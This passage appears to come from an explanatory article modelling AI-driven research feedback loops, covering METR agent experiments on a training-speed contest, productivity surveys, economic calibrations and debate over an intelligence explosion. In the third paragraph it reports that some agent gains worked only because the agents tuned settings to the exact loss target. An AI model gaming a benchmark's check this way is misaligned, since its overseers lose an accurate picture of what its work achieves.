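Six models then worked on the problem without human help, starting from the record of March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had access to 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR re-tested it. The other four reached expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 percent.

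As spending on the newer models rose into the thousands of dollars, each doubling added a roughly similar gain, so each extra dollar bought less. Cunningham and colleagues describe performance as roughly levelling off in the low thousands of dollars. They compare the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. More agents empty those branches sooner but reach no higher, which would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

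Some of the gains were also of doubtful value. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Many of the changes were small adjustments to settings, and some worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact loss target. METR did not count earlier runs from an older starting point because the agents appeared to remember records that people had set after that point.

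The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. If 1 percent costs $1,000 rather than $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

The setup may also have made the agents look worse than they are. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, and many were probably wasteful, although METR doubts that a more efficient setup would find much larger improvements. The starting code already included some improvements found by AI. The agents also worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person working with an agent could achieve.

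The flattening curves suggest that buying more AI labour soon stops helping on a problem like this. But ε_R concerns the effect of better models, and those results are more favourable to feedback. The horizon rose from zero for Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, to $3,300 for Opus 4.8 less than a year later.

### How much faster researchers think they work

Surveys cover people and AI working together. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4- to 2-fold. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff put their own gain at about fourfold. Both organisations urge great caution about these figures.

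Randomised trials would be more reliable, but they are hard to run. In a METR study from early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random. On average, AI made them slower. METR expanded the study to 57 developers later that year, but reported that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their records of time spent were unreliable.

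Output is easier to count than time saved. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. We still can't easily tell how much the extra code contributes to new discoveries.

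Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would overstate the rise in research effort, because research also needs compute. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending and σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is one. A fourfold gain in every researcher's productivity then raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

### Fifteen percent per ECI point

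Cunningham and colleagues use these figures for a rough calibration. They measure capability as exp(ECI), so ε_R is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. With r at 1 and ε_C at 6.5, the product exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

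To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came entirely from those 16 points, research effort rose by ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent, per point. The product r × ε_R × ε_C is then 0.56. With φ at 0.4, the feedback strength, which also counts the direct effect of past discoveries, would be 0.74.

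Feedback can still have a large effect when the product is below one, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If staff and experimental compute grow steadily and training compute stays fixed, feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − product). With a product of 0.56, efficiency grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, but the growth rate stays constant.

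The table shows how the product changes with r and with the speed-up over the 16 points. The eightfold column is hypothetical.

| Return to research, r | Twofold speed-up | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.60 |

If r is 1, the speed-up would have to be nearly 12-fold for the product to reach one. With the estimate of r for language models, a 3.7-fold speed-up is enough, which is slightly less than Anthropic's staff reported. The conclusion can therefore change with the estimate of r, even without new evidence about how useful AI is.

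The slope of 6.5 is probably too high for compute alone, because newer models also benefit from better methods, but part of that error cancels. The product r × ε_C can be calculated without the slope, by dividing the ECI points gained each year from better algorithms by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues' regression on compute and release date implies a gain of about 8.8 points a year at fixed compute. If research effort triples each year, the threshold becomes about 12 percent per point, and a fourfold speed-up gives a product of 0.69.

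A different way of estimating ε_R makes the loop look much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues show that if effective AI labour is C^γ × K, where K is the inference compute used for research, then

ε_R = γ × S_K

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold, AI labour would have to take up at least half of all research spending. If its share were 10 percent, the product would be only 0.10 to 0.20. There are almost no data on the true share.

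Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think ε_R is rising. They argue that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

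An average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. Suppose the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last four doubled it again. The average is still 9 percent per point, but over the last four points it is 17 percent, above the threshold. Measurements for successive models would show whether such an increase has happened.

### Naam's objection

Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 in the calibration. The cost-share method gives the same range if AI labour makes up 10 percent of research spending. If salaries make up a third of research spending, the two- to fourfold personal speed-up in the survey figures implies a product of 0.09 to 0.19.

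Naam also argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

One reply is that r may be well above 1. Eth and Davidson find that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. But if the product is 0.1 to 0.2 when r is 1, even an r of 4, the top of their range, would raise it only to 0.4 to 0.8.

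The better reply is that Naam's estimate describes current conditions. If laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on AI labour, ε_R rises even if the models' skills improve no faster than before. With γ at 0.3, increasing that share from 10 to 60 percent would raise the product from about 0.2 to 1.2, if compute for experiments did not become the bottleneck. The shift at OpenAI makes this a serious possibility, although the share could still be small after a 100-fold increase if it began near zero.

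Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026. METR did find in its October assessment that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but reinforcement learning or a larger research staff could also explain the speedup.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Smith (2026), who published Naam's essay, argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that safety debates probably shouldn't centre on whether an explosion will happen. Smith expects AI to become superhuman at most things soon even without one.

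Forecasts also differ in the event they predict. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, though such a system could exist without accelerating progress.
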